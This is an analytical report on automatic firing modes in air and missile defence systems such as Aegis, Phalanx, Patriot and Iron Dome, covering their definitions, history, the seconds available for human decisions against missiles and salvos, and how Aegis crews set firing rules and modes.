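# Automatic Firing in Air and Missile Defence as a Precedent for Autonomous Weapons

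## What it means for an air defence system to fire automatically

An air defence system is a set of radars, computers and weapons that finds and destroys aircraft, missiles or rockets heading for a ship, a base or a city. Many of these systems have a setting in which the computer launches interceptors or fires a gun while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces have had this setting since around 1980, long before diplomats began to discuss "autonomous weapons". They wanted it because a fast missile, or many missiles at once, can leave a crew too little time to approve each shot. The best-known examples are the American Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot and the Israeli Iron Dome.

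### From detection to the check of the result

When a missile flies towards a warship, the ship's radar detects it by sending out radio pulses and receiving an echo. One echo gives only a position at one moment, so the computer links successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course. Every later step uses the track, so an error in it carries through to the end.

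The computer then assigns the track to a category, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, based on limited evidence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that air defence systems generally recognise threats by trajectory and velocity. Its example is Phalanx, the gun that many warships carry as a last defence. The Phalanx computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. It ignores objects above or below preset speeds, which the crew can adjust by hand. These checks show that an object is moving like an attacking missile, but they don't prove that it is one.

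Identification is the separate judgement of whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown. It usually relies on IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer confirms that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer does not confirm that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed. According to SIPRI, close-in guns such as Phalanx mostly do not use IFF. Crews generally also load the flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft into a system during operations, and use them to mark out zones where firing is safe.

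The computer then ranks the threats. A close-in gun generally targets whichever object poses the most imminent danger to the ship. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land and uses the prediction to determine whether the rocket warrants an interceptor. Next, the computer plots possible points of interception and pairs the target with a launcher. The interceptor launches or the gun opens fire, and the radar data then show whether the target is gone or needs another shot. The engagement runs from the decision to fire to this last check. Soldiers call the whole chain the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain". Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains both terms in a short history of such weapons, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

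People can act at several points in this chain. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) divides it into three stages, with operators in the first and last. During detection and assessment, operators consult their rules of engagement (the orders that state when they may use force) as part of judging whether an object is a threat. The command computer then ranks the threats using priorities that people programmed earlier. At the firing stage, a person either approves the launch or supervises it. Before any missile appears, other people have set the speed limits, loaded the flight paths and switched the system on, and their choices can affect the outcome more than anything the operator does in the last seconds.

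### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

An air defence system's computer may do much the same work in semi-automatic and automatic modes up to the moment of firing. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends and prepares a shot, and a person must approve it. In automatic mode, the system fires on targets that meet preset criteria unless a person stops it. If the operator does nothing, whether from hesitation, confusion or overload, the system fires only in automatic mode.

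Much of the literature describes the same contrast by the human's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement. A human "on the loop" watches while the system engages by itself and can stop it, an arrangement also called supervised autonomy. Human Rights Watch, whose typology SIPRI reproduces, adds weapons with the human "out of the loop", which select targets and use force with no human input or interaction. The terms vary, and Bode and Watts write of "manual" and "automatic" mode. Their manual mode covers both an operator who deliberates about a target before attacking it and one who picks from a list that the computer suggests.

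Approving a shot can also differ little from being able to veto it. An operator who must approve a launch within moments, on information that only the computer has had time to process, has something close to a veto. This is one starting point for Bode and Watts's argument that human control over these systems has lost much of its meaning.

### Why a supervised system counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, applies the term "autonomous weapon" to any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This is broader than the everyday meaning, a weapon that nobody watches.

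A Phalanx gun in automatic mode meets each part of the directive's definition. A person activates it by switching it on in that mode. The computer then chooses one of the tracks it is following, which is target selection as the directive defines it (the identification of an individual target, or a specific group, for engagement), and the gun fires without anyone having to do anything more. A supervisor can interrupt, but the gun still meets the definition because the test is whether the weapon can proceed without a person. The glossary expressly includes operator-supervised systems whose operators can override them.

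Under the directive, switching Phalanx on to engage any missile heading for the ship does not count as selecting a target. The directive classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" only if it is intended to engage just the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Anything approaching the ship at missile speed is a general class of targets, so it does not qualify.

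The classification of a system that has both modes but spends most of its time in the semi-automatic one is more open to dispute. The directive classes such systems as autonomous weapons, so a Patriot battery counts as one even when its crew approves every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives more weight to how a force uses the weapon. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but, according to the company in 2023, leaves the final decision on each target to an operator. The article treats the drone as an autonomous weapon run as a semi-autonomous one. On this view, a Patriot battery's category changes with its mode. The directive's approach is more useful for deciding what to test and review before a system enters service, but the mode matters more than the category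 for understanding a particular shooting.

Neither approach depends on how sophisticated the machine is, so an older gun with a few fixed rules meets the American definition as fully as a drone with modern image recognition would. SIPRI reports an open debate over whether "autonomous" is the right word for software that compares a target's signature with a stored template and cannot learn new signatures in the field. Technically, such software is closer to plain automation.

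The directive's wording dates from January 2023, and in mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. Under the 2023 text, most supervised defences of this kind are exempt from the special senior approval that other autonomous weapons need.

### Where the four systems came from

Research traces automated air defence in the United States to two fears. Japanese suicide aircraft attacked the US fleet in mass raids off Okinawa in 1945, and soon afterwards an atomic air attack on the United States itself became conceivable. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was built in response to the second threat and directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. It took in data from radars around the edge of the country, generated tracks automatically and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators then gave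 the order to attack. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units, without a person relaying them. In 1956 the US Navy began work on a smaller counterpart for groups of warships, the Naval Tactical Data System.

Computers took over tracking first, while people still gave the order to fire. Automatic gun control had begun earlier on a smaller scale. SIPRI counts the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory invented during the Second World War, as the first automatic air defence system. By the 1980s American forces had systems that could carry out every step, including firing.

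Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for large warships, and RCA was its original main contractor. It links a radar that can follow more than 100 targets at once to a central computer and the ship's missiles, so one system covers the whole sequence "from detection to kill" (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*, 2021). The Navy put a first development model of the radar on a test ship in 1973 and commissioned the first Aegis ship, the cruiser *Ticonderoga*, in 1983. Aegis protects its own ship and the aircraft carriers and other vessels that sail with it. It fires mainly the Standard Missile family and the shorter-range Evolved SeaSparrow against aircraft and missiles. The Navy's page lists 84 American ships with the system, but that figure is older than the page's date, since the page also describes deliveries planned for 2018 as still to come.

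Phalanx has the much narrower job of defending the area immediately around one ship. It is a fast-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-supplied missiles that flew low over the water, which increased concern that ships could not react in time. General Dynamics developed Phalanx in response, and the US Navy accepted it at the end of the 1970s. A land version, Centurion C-RAM, defends bases. Bode and Watts put Phalanx production at more than 850 units by 2017, for over twenty states.

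Patriot is a US Army system, built by Raytheon and introduced in the 1980s. A battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers, all mobile, and it fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles to protect bases, troops and cities. According to Work, Patriot and Aegis introduced an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and both can quickly revert to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

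Iron Dome, the newest of the four systems, entered service in 2011. The Israeli company Rafael developed it to intercept short-range rockets and artillery shells with a small guided missile called Tamir. It covers a city or a stretch of border, rather than a single ship or base as Phalanx does, so its operation depends heavily on predicting where a rocket will land.

### How common such systems are

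SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. The figure is rough, because SIPRI's map of these countries covers both "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems, and the oldest model still in use at the time of the count was the S-75 Dvina, a Soviet missile system from 1957. A country that owns one of these systems may not use its automatic mode, and the system may not have one. Across all types of weapon, SIPRI identified 154 systems with some autonomous targeting. It judged that 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement and that 50 were aids to human decisions. For another 31, mostly air defence systems, SIPRI could not tell from public sources whether they could fire by themselves.

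Bode and Watts examined a smaller set of systems in more detail. Their companion dataset, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode 2021), describes the automatic features of 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated. It is therefore a better guide to what the systems can do, but it does not show how often crews use those features. SIPRI also found information on states' rules of engagement too scarce for detailed comparison.

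Automatic firing in air defence is therefore old and widespread, though in many states little is known about its actual use. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty on such weapons, describes the older systems as largely defensive, often fixed in place close to their operators, and limited to set target profiles. A weapon can meet the same American definition without most of these restrictions. Work's example is LOCAAS, a small American munition developed in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target library. Its tests succeeded, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

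The argument from speed is now used well beyond missile defence. American targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, says that the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Whether air defence is a precedent for such systems depends on which limits came with automatic firing, how well those limits held, and whether a weapon that searches for its targets could operate within them.

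## How many seconds an incoming missile leaves for a human decision

A crew's time to decide on a shot is the time between the radar first detecting the missile and the missile hitting, minus the seconds the computer needs to build a track, the seconds the launcher needs, and the interceptor's flight time. This leaves almost no time against some missiles and a minute or more against others, although a crew that could easily approve a shot at one missile in the second group may still fail against ten.

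### One missile close to the sea

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The distance at which it comes into view is roughly

d = 4.12 (√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometres, h1 is the height of the radar antenna in metres and h2 is the height of the missile in metres.

A straight line from height h that just touches the Earth's surface is about √(2Rh) long, where R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. The missile comes into view when its line and the radar's meet end to end, so the formula adds the two lengths. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little past the visible horizon. Engineers allow for this by multiplying R by 4/3, which makes the constant 4.12 when heights are in metres and distance is in kilometres. RF Essentials, a commercial engineering site, uses the same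 method and gets 31.8 km for a radar at 30 m and a missile at 5 m. A marine radar manual on ManualsLib has the same rule in nautical miles, with 2.2 in place of 4.12.

For a radar at a height of 20 m and a missile flying at 5 m, the radar horizon is about 27.6 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, while one travelling at 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, takes about 32 seconds.

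Raising the radar to 30 m adds only 14 seconds against the slower missile and 5 against the faster one. Weather also changes the horizon, since some layers of air trap radar waves near the surface and extend it, while others shorten it. The radar may detect the missile later than the formula predicts, because it has to pick a small object out of the echoes from the sea.

The rest of the budget depends on where the interceptor meets the missile. If that point is r kilometres from the ship, the time left for a person is

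T = (d − r)/v − r/u − m

where v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed (both in kilometres per second) and m is the time the machine needs for tracking and launch. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, a US Navy article, writes that Aegis compresses the whole detect-to-engage sequence into seconds, but gives no exact figure. The values here are therefore illustrative: 8 seconds to build a firm track, 4 seconds to launch, and an interceptor that averages 800 metres per second.

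| Interceptor meets the missile at | Left for a person, missile at 300 m/s | Left for a person, missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 13 km from the ship | 21 seconds | none (11 seconds short) |
| 5 km from the ship | 57 seconds | 8 seconds |

Letting the missile come closer gives the crew more time to decide but takes away their chance of a second shot. If the interceptor misses at 5 km, the slower missile reaches the ship 17 seconds later and the faster one 6 seconds later. A crew that wants time for another shot has to decide on the first much earlier, so the 57 and 8 seconds are close to an upper limit on decision time.

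Commander Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the destroyer USS *Carney* in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024, described the time for dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile, from start to finish, as "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* also reports his remark that this took full confidence in the ship's tactical action officers, who direct its weapons. People can therefore still take part when there are only nine seconds, but they have almost no time to investigate a doubtful track.

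### The missile that reached USS *Gravely*

On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot it down. In its release, CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, did not say which weapon the ship used or how close the missile came. CNN then reported, citing four US officials, that a Phalanx gun had destroyed the missile about one mile from the ship. A senior defence official confirmed the use of Phalanx and put the distance at less than a nautical mile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

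The type of missile is not public. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives about 1,100 km/h as the likely speed of one Houthi model, the Al Mandeb 2. That is 306 metres per second, close to the speed of the slower missile in the table. At that speed, a missile one mile away is about 5 seconds from the ship, which is too little time for an officer to receive, judge and approve a request to fire. The gun is therefore useful at that distance only if someone has already given it permission to fire.

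The missile's speed does not explain how it got so close. A missile at that speed and a height of 5 metres would have been above the horizon of a radar mounted 20 metres up for about 85 seconds before it came within a mile. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a CNN account that US destroyers had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. At eight miles, a missile flying at that speed is about 42 seconds from impact. The defence official would not say why *Gravely* had used its last-ditch gun, and rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. The radar may have picked the missile up late, an earlier interceptor may have missed, or the crew may have hesitated.

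The engagement is good evidence that a ship needs a last layer of defence that can fire without a fresh approval, but weak evidence that people had too little time to make the earlier decisions. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* calls Phalanx an automated system, but that describes what the gun can do and doesn't establish which mode the crew had chosen.

### Rockets and ballistic missiles

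Rockets and ballistic missiles climb high above the horizon, so their flight time matters more than the curve of the Earth. An object launched at 45 degrees over flat ground, with no air resistance, flies for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is now the range in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Real weapons differ because their motors burn for part of the flight and they can fly steeper or flatter paths, but the estimate is still close to the published times where these exist.

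| Weapon or distance | Estimated flight time | Published flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired from 4 km | 29 seconds | |
| Rocket fired from 10 km | 45 seconds | |
| Rocket fired from 40 km | 90 seconds | |
| Iraq's Al Samoud, about 150 km | 2.9 minutes | 3–4 minutes |
| Iraq's Al Hussein, about 650 km | 6.1 minutes | 6–7 minutes |
| Iran to Israel, about 2,000 km | 10.6 minutes | 10–12 minutes |

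The Iraqi times come from Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), an MIT course presentation. For Iran's missiles, *All 14 people killed were not in bomb shelters* (The Times of Israel) gives around 10 minutes, and *How long will it take for Iranian ballistic missiles and drones* (The Week, 2025) gives 12 minutes.

Short-range rockets leave the least time for a human decision. Suppose, again for illustration, that tracking and launch take 12 seconds, the interceptor flies for 12 seconds, and it must meet the rocket at least 5 seconds before the rocket would land. A rocket fired from 4 km away lands in 29 seconds, so a person has no time to decide. A person has about 16 seconds if the rocket comes from 10 km away and about a minute if it comes from 40 km. A system that protects towns near a border can therefore leave a person anywhere from no time to about a minute,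 depending on where the launcher is.

A single ballistic missile usually leaves enough time for a human decision. Bertuccelli divides a Patriot engagement into three steps before the interceptor's launch. Detecting the enemy missile's launch takes about 20 seconds. The tactical control officer then takes 10 to 60 seconds to check the track, its predicted point of impact and its identity. Choosing a launcher and loading the data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds. The three steps take 50 to 100 seconds in total, which would leave at least 80 seconds for the interceptor's flight against an Al Samoud and more than four minutes against an Al Hussein.

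A battery under attack may have less than the missile's full flight time, because other sensors may not warn it at the moment of launch. In June 2025 Iran fired on Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saying that the Patriot crews there had about "120 seconds to either succeed or fail". Two minutes is a round number from a speech that praised the soldiers, but it is probably a better guide to the time a crew really has than the missile's flight time. It would still be enough to approve a shot at one missile, even at the slow end of Bertuccelli's range.

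### Many missiles at once

An officer who must approve every shot can run out of time even when each missile alone would leave plenty, because the officer can consider only one target at a time. Suppose *N* missiles come into view together and one officer takes *a* seconds to approve each engagement. Approving them all takes *N* × *a* seconds, so if the window for decisions is *W* seconds, the officer can handle at most *W* ÷ *a* missiles, rounded down.

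The longest window in the first table is 57 seconds, and the fastest approval in Bertuccelli's range takes about 10 seconds. Both numbers are illustrative. At that pace, the officer approves the fifth engagement at 50 seconds. The sixth approval would come at 60 seconds, too late for the interceptor to reach the missile, so approving each shot separately fails at six missiles. With the 8-second window, it fails at one missile because even the first approval comes too late.

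Several changes move the limit, and some change what the officer is doing:

- Spacing the missiles out helps a great deal. If they appear 5 seconds apart, the queue grows by only 5 seconds with each new missile, and the officer keeps up until the eleventh. At intervals of 10 seconds or more, no queue forms.
- Two officers who split the targets can handle ten.
- Approving faster helps on paper, but thirty missiles in 57 seconds would allow 1.9 seconds each, which is long enough to press a button and too short to check anything.
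- One approval for the whole group removes the queue, but the officer has then judged the group and not its members, and a friendly aircraft among them could pass unnoticed.

The example assumes a fixed time per approval, which is optimistic because checking each object gets harder as more objects appear. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer commander says verifying tracks is hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Radars and operators can also swap two tracks that lie close together, so a label that was right a minute ago may now be on the wrong object. If each extra missile adds one second to every check in the example, the officer's limit drops from five missiles to four.

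Drones make this worse mainly because they are hard to identify. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that he recognises a missile by its origin and speed, whereas drones "just act like airplanes", which may be friendly. A drone from Iran takes hours to reach Israel, so the defenders have time, but they lack a reliable way to tell it from their own aircraft, and automatic firing doesn't provide one. People also misidentify aircraft, as the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* did in December 2024 when they shot down an American fighter.

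The Iranian attack on Al Udeid Air Base allows a rough estimate of how long a crew had to decide on each missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* reports two Patriot batteries and about 44 soldiers on the base. Estimates of the salvo run from 14 missiles to 19, according to California Insider's *How 44 US Soldiers Defended a Key Base From Iranian Missile Attack*. If the batteries split the targets evenly, each had seven to ten in about 120 seconds, or 12 to 17 seconds per missile, with no time set aside for the interceptors' flight. A crew that needed 10 seconds for each check could just about have approved every engagement separately. At 30 seconds it could have approved four, and at 60 seconds two. The Pentagon later said that one missile hit the base. These figures fit group approval or automatic fire better than a series of careful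 individual decisions, but they don't show which the crews used.

### The Iranian salvos of 2025 and 2026

Iran's attacks on Israel left the defenders more minutes per missile but involved many more missiles. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), a report from JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, says Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles over 12 days in the war of June 2025. The Israeli military counted about 550. The size of each wave matters more for the queue than these totals. *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (Cicurel, 2025) counts 12 waves of 20 to 33 missiles on the first three nights, and mostly smaller ones afterwards. Iran War Dispatches' *Iran missile launches slowing; drone interceptor weakness exposed in war* gives a higher figure of 40 to 50 missiles in regular salvos.

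Approving interceptions one at a time for a wave of 33 missiles takes five and a half minutes at 10 seconds each, about half the flight time from Iran. At 30 seconds each it takes more than 16 minutes, and the last missiles land before anyone approves their interception. But the defenders did not have to engage every missile. By Cicurel's count they tried to intercept 322 of the 574, or 56 percent, and the rest probably failed in flight or fell on open ground. At that rate, a wave of 33 missiles contains about 18 targets, which take three minutes to approve at 10 seconds each and nine at 30. Israel and the United States also divided the work among many batteries and ships. By this arithmetic, approving each engagement in the 2025 waves was possible but tight, provided the warning came at launch and the computer did the sorting.

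Israel's Arrow system combined data from every platform in the network and recommended which units should fire, at which missiles and in which order. The word "recommended" suggests that people made the final decision, but when they were given a ranked list of 18 pairings of units and missiles, their role may have been little more than a veto.

The largest waves were not the most successful, which suggests that the queue for human approval was not the main weakness. Israel intercepted 90 to 93 percent of the missiles that threatened populated areas over the whole war, but only 83 percent after 18 June, by which time Iran had switched to smaller, more frequent waves. Cicurel attributes the drop partly to more advanced missiles and to cluster warheads, which scatter smaller bombs. Some missiles in early barrages got through, including one that hit the Israeli military headquarters in Tel Aviv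 on the first night. But a missile can get through because an interceptor missed or because approval came late, and public figures do not separate the two.

Missiles also came in waves in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran's first salvo of about 30 ballistic missiles came at 11:10 Turkish time, and another wave had followed by 11:28, according to TRT World's *A numbers game in the sky*. With 18 minutes between them, one wave has landed before the next arrives, so the crew does not carry a backlog from one to the next. The United Arab Emirates reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days. That averages one every 17 minutes, which any crew could handle, but they did not arrive evenly. Iran War Dispatches cites video of salvos of ten or more, while noting that these had become the exception. Long War Journal's *Iranian ballistic missile operations* (2026) counts more than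 1,400 missiles by the ceasefire of 8 April. It lists later attacks, up to 27 June, of between 2 and about 30 missiles each, but each total covers a whole operation, which may have included several waves.

Large salvos also use up interceptors. Doctrine typically calls for two or three at each target, according to Mint's *Iran's Missile Barrage Tests Whether US Has Enough Interceptors*, so a wave of 30 missiles could take 60 to 90. Automatic firing saves seconds but no interceptors, and a system that fires at too many objects could empty its launchers sooner. Turse (2026) reported in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* that by July 2026 Iran was mixing attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles while American stocks ran short. The missiles shorten the crew's time for each decision while the drones add objects that someone has to identify.

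### Time before the missile appears

Defenders usually have far longer to prepare for an attack than to approve each interception. In June 2025 Israeli civilians received warning of Iranian launches up to 30 minutes before the missiles arrived, according to Long War Journal (2025). The flight takes 10 to 12 minutes, so the longest warnings presumably relied on signs that Iran was preparing to fire. In half an hour a commander can clear friendly aircraft from part of the sky, choose what to protect first, and decide whether to switch to automatic mode.

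Ship crews can have even longer to prepare. Defense One (2025) reported a US vice admiral's conference account of the destroyer USS *Stockdale*, which later came under Houthi attack. He said its sailors used threat data from a shore base to adjust the radar and their tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before they entered the danger area. Robertson likewise credited *Carney*'s crew with carrying out "all of our pre-planned responses". In those cases, people had made much of the decision before the enemy fired, and they used the seconds afterwards to recognise which plan applied.

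Such planning can include hard choices about which missiles to let through. When Iran attacked in October 2024, Israel had already evacuated several bases. It concentrated its Arrow interceptors on key assets, especially radars, and let some missiles strike elsewhere. No officer could have made those choices one missile at a time as about 180 of them arrived.

A faster missile or a larger salvo leaves less time to approve shots, but it does not shorten the hours beforehand, when people can write rules for automatic firing. The weakness of those rules is that they cover objects nobody has yet seen. An officer approving a shot can notice that a track looks like an airliner, whereas a rule written six hours earlier can exclude airliners only through the speeds, heights and zones its author thought of, and the computer will apply it to whatever appears.

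## How Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome are set to fire on their own

Crews differ in how much control they have over the rules that let their systems fire. An Aegis crew writes its own rules, condition by condition. A Phalanx crew adjusts a few limits on a rule that the manufacturer built into the gun, and a Patriot crew mostly chooses between two modes. An Iron Dome crew, as far as outsiders can tell, marks the areas to protect and lets the computer sort the rockets.

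*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot among the weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, so the military should certify the design before it awards a contract. Patriot's history supports this argument, but Aegis is a partial exception because its crews can change those conditions while at sea.

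### The rules an Aegis crew writes

A doctrine statement is a preset rule in Aegis that triggers an automatic response when a track meets set conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat system manuals, requires a manual to cover how the crew inserts doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then head of the Aegis missile defence programme, said in *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an interview from about 2021 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the crew sets the rules ahead of time and the system then behaves according to them.

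Aegis also has rules for identification and for what the screens display, and Druggan said that crews use them every day. An identification rule could, for example, label every aircraft that leaves a hostile coast without answering IFF as an assumed enemy. If a firing rule has "assumed enemy" among its conditions, it uses that label as evidence, though the people who wrote the two rules may never have considered them together.

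Real firing rules are secret. The one below is invented, and a real one would probably have more conditions.

If a track

- is in the air and its identification is unknown or hostile,
- is moving faster than 250 metres per second,
- is lower than 100 metres,
- is less than 25 km from the ship, and
- lies on a bearing between 200 and 310 degrees (roughly south-south-west to north-west),

then launch two interceptors at it.

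Suppose the radar picks up two objects. The column headings in the table give their true nature, which the computer does not know.

| Condition | Track 1: a sea-skimming missile | Track 2: a friendly fighter whose IFF has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown or hostile | Unknown: met | Unknown: met |
| Faster than 250 m/s | 290 m/s: met | 230 m/s: not met |
| Lower than 100 m | 5 m: met | 600 m: not met |
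| Closer than 25 km | 27 km: not met yet | 20 km: met |
| Bearing 200 to 310 degrees | 265 degrees: met | 240 degrees: met |

Track 1 takes about 7 seconds to cover the two kilometres to the range limit. All the conditions then hold, and the system starts a launch. With the same illustrative figures as before (4 seconds to launch and an interceptor that averages 800 metres per second), the first interceptor meets the missile about 17.5 km from the ship, 26 seconds after the rule takes effect. If the rule only recommended the shot and an officer took 20 seconds to approve it, the interceptor would meet the missile about 13 km from the ship. The ship would then have over 4 km less distance in which to try again.

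Track 2, the fighter, is closer to the ship than Track 1, but the system does not fire at it because it is too slow and too high to meet the rule's conditions. If the pilot dives to 80 metres and accelerates to 260 metres per second, perhaps to escape an enemy missile, the fighter meets every condition and the system fires at it.

The crew could add a condition that the track's predicted path must pass within 2 km of the ship. The system would then not fire automatically on a fighter that is only crossing the area, but it would also not fire automatically on a missile aimed at the aircraft carrier 5 km away that the Aegis ship is there to protect. Each condition added to protect friendly aircraft also prevents automatic fire at some enemy missiles.

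The computer tests estimates against all these limits. Druggan spoke of an "error budget" that covers uncertainty about the ship's own position, errors in the radar beams and the interceptor's flight, and above all uncertainty about the target's position, since the target moves while the computer processes the echo. A fighter flying at 240 metres per second could briefly register as 255 and pass the speed test. Raising the limit to 280 would protect it, but would also exempt a missile that cruises at 270.

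Druggan described a network, Naval Integrated Fire Control-Counter Air, that lets newer Aegis ships use another sensor's data to fire at missiles still below their own radar horizon. If that sensor detects a missile 100 km from the ship, flying at 300 metres per second, the missile will take more than five and a half minutes to reach it, compared with about 92 seconds from the ship's own radar horizon. But the data arrive later, and any error in the other sensor's position adds to the error in the track. Druggan did not say whether crews let doctrine statements trigger firing on these tracks.

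### Modes and switches in Aegis

The system can act on a rule only if the crew has also chosen a mode that allows it. Druggan described four modes. In manual mode a person does everything. In semi-automatic mode the system suggests an action. In Auto it processes the engagement up to the launch and "in some cases can push the button". Auto-Special is fully automatic, and he said crews use it only in certain situations.

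His account doesn't clearly distinguish the last two modes. He said that both can produce an automated response, but also that the crew can decide whether a person stays in the loop at the end. If the crew keeps a person there, Auto works as a semi-automatic mode in which the computer does more of the preparation. We therefore can't tell whether anyone approved a shot just from knowing that the ship was "in Auto".

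The officers and sailors on watch control a separate switch with a firing and a non-firing position. Neither Auto nor Auto-Special can launch a missile while the switch is at non-firing. An automatic launch therefore needs an active rule, a track that meets that rule, a mode that permits launch without approval, and the switch at firing.

The system can't fire if any one of these conditions is missing, which is a strength of the design. The risk is that whoever supplies the last one in effect orders the shot. If the rule is active, the mode is Auto-Special and a matching track is already on the screen, moving the switch to firing launches missiles, even if the person who moved it only meant to get ready. Patriot crews made this mistake in 2003 with a different kind of switch.

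The crew also sets the radar's priorities before an engagement. Older Aegis ships ran separate computer programs for aircraft and ballistic missiles, and switched between them. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which now develops Aegis, explained in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that a planning tool now lets the crew divide the radar's effort between the two missions according to the ship's position and the threats it expects that day. A ship that has put most of that effort into ballistic missiles could have less to spare for aircraft and cruise missiles.

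Once an engagement begins, the computer pairs weapons with targets and schedules the launches. One reason to automate this is that many of the ship's missiles need a separate radar on the ship, called an illuminator, to light up the target in the last part of the flight. A cruiser has four illuminators and a destroyer three, so if several interceptors will arrive close together, the computer must stagger them so that each has a free illuminator. An officer can approve this schedule but could hardly work it out by hand during a raid. Newer missiles such as the SM-6 carry their own radar, which eases the limit.

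Calabrese said that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start and that crews choose how far to trust it. He described newer software that shows operators a probability or the reasons behind a recommendation so that they can overrule it, which the US Navy calls "command by negation". He also said there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". That claim is too general, because Robertson's officers on *Carney* still took part in engagements that lasted between nine and 20 seconds, and slower missiles leave more time. Lockheed Martin also has an interest in the claim because it sells the automation. The claim is most plausible for a raid, where the scheduling has to account for every missile at once.

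### What the Aegis crew sees, and who is responsible for the rules

The crew follows the battle on shared screens and individual consoles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes four flat screens on an early Aegis cruiser, USS *Vincennes*, each 42 inches square. They showed every track as a symbol with a line for its speed and direction, over a map with air routes and range rings. Operators could label a track with up to 24 characters. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to select the track and read it on a small display on their own console.

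This matters even more when the system fires by itself. If a rule depends on altitude and the main screen does not show it, a supervisor watching only that screen cannot tell whether a track is about to meet the rule. Aegis displays have changed a great deal since 1988, but Druggan still thought better ones could greatly improve how people perform.

The ship's captain is accountable for the rules. Druggan said that the commanding officer answers for any weapon that leaves the ship, which is why the captain can set different levels of control. A captain can also inherit a predecessor's assumptions, as the written battle instructions on *Vincennes* show. An earlier captain signed them in 1985, and other Pacific Fleet cruisers then used them as a model. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship in 1988, modified them with his own orders. These instructions were for people and were separate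 from the doctrine statements in the computer.

Entering a rule is a separate step from turning it on, so a crew can store a rule for later. Investigators can check afterwards which rules were active. After the shooting, they had a Navy laboratory analyse the ship's data tapes to establish, among other things, which doctrine the crew had "enabled and entered".

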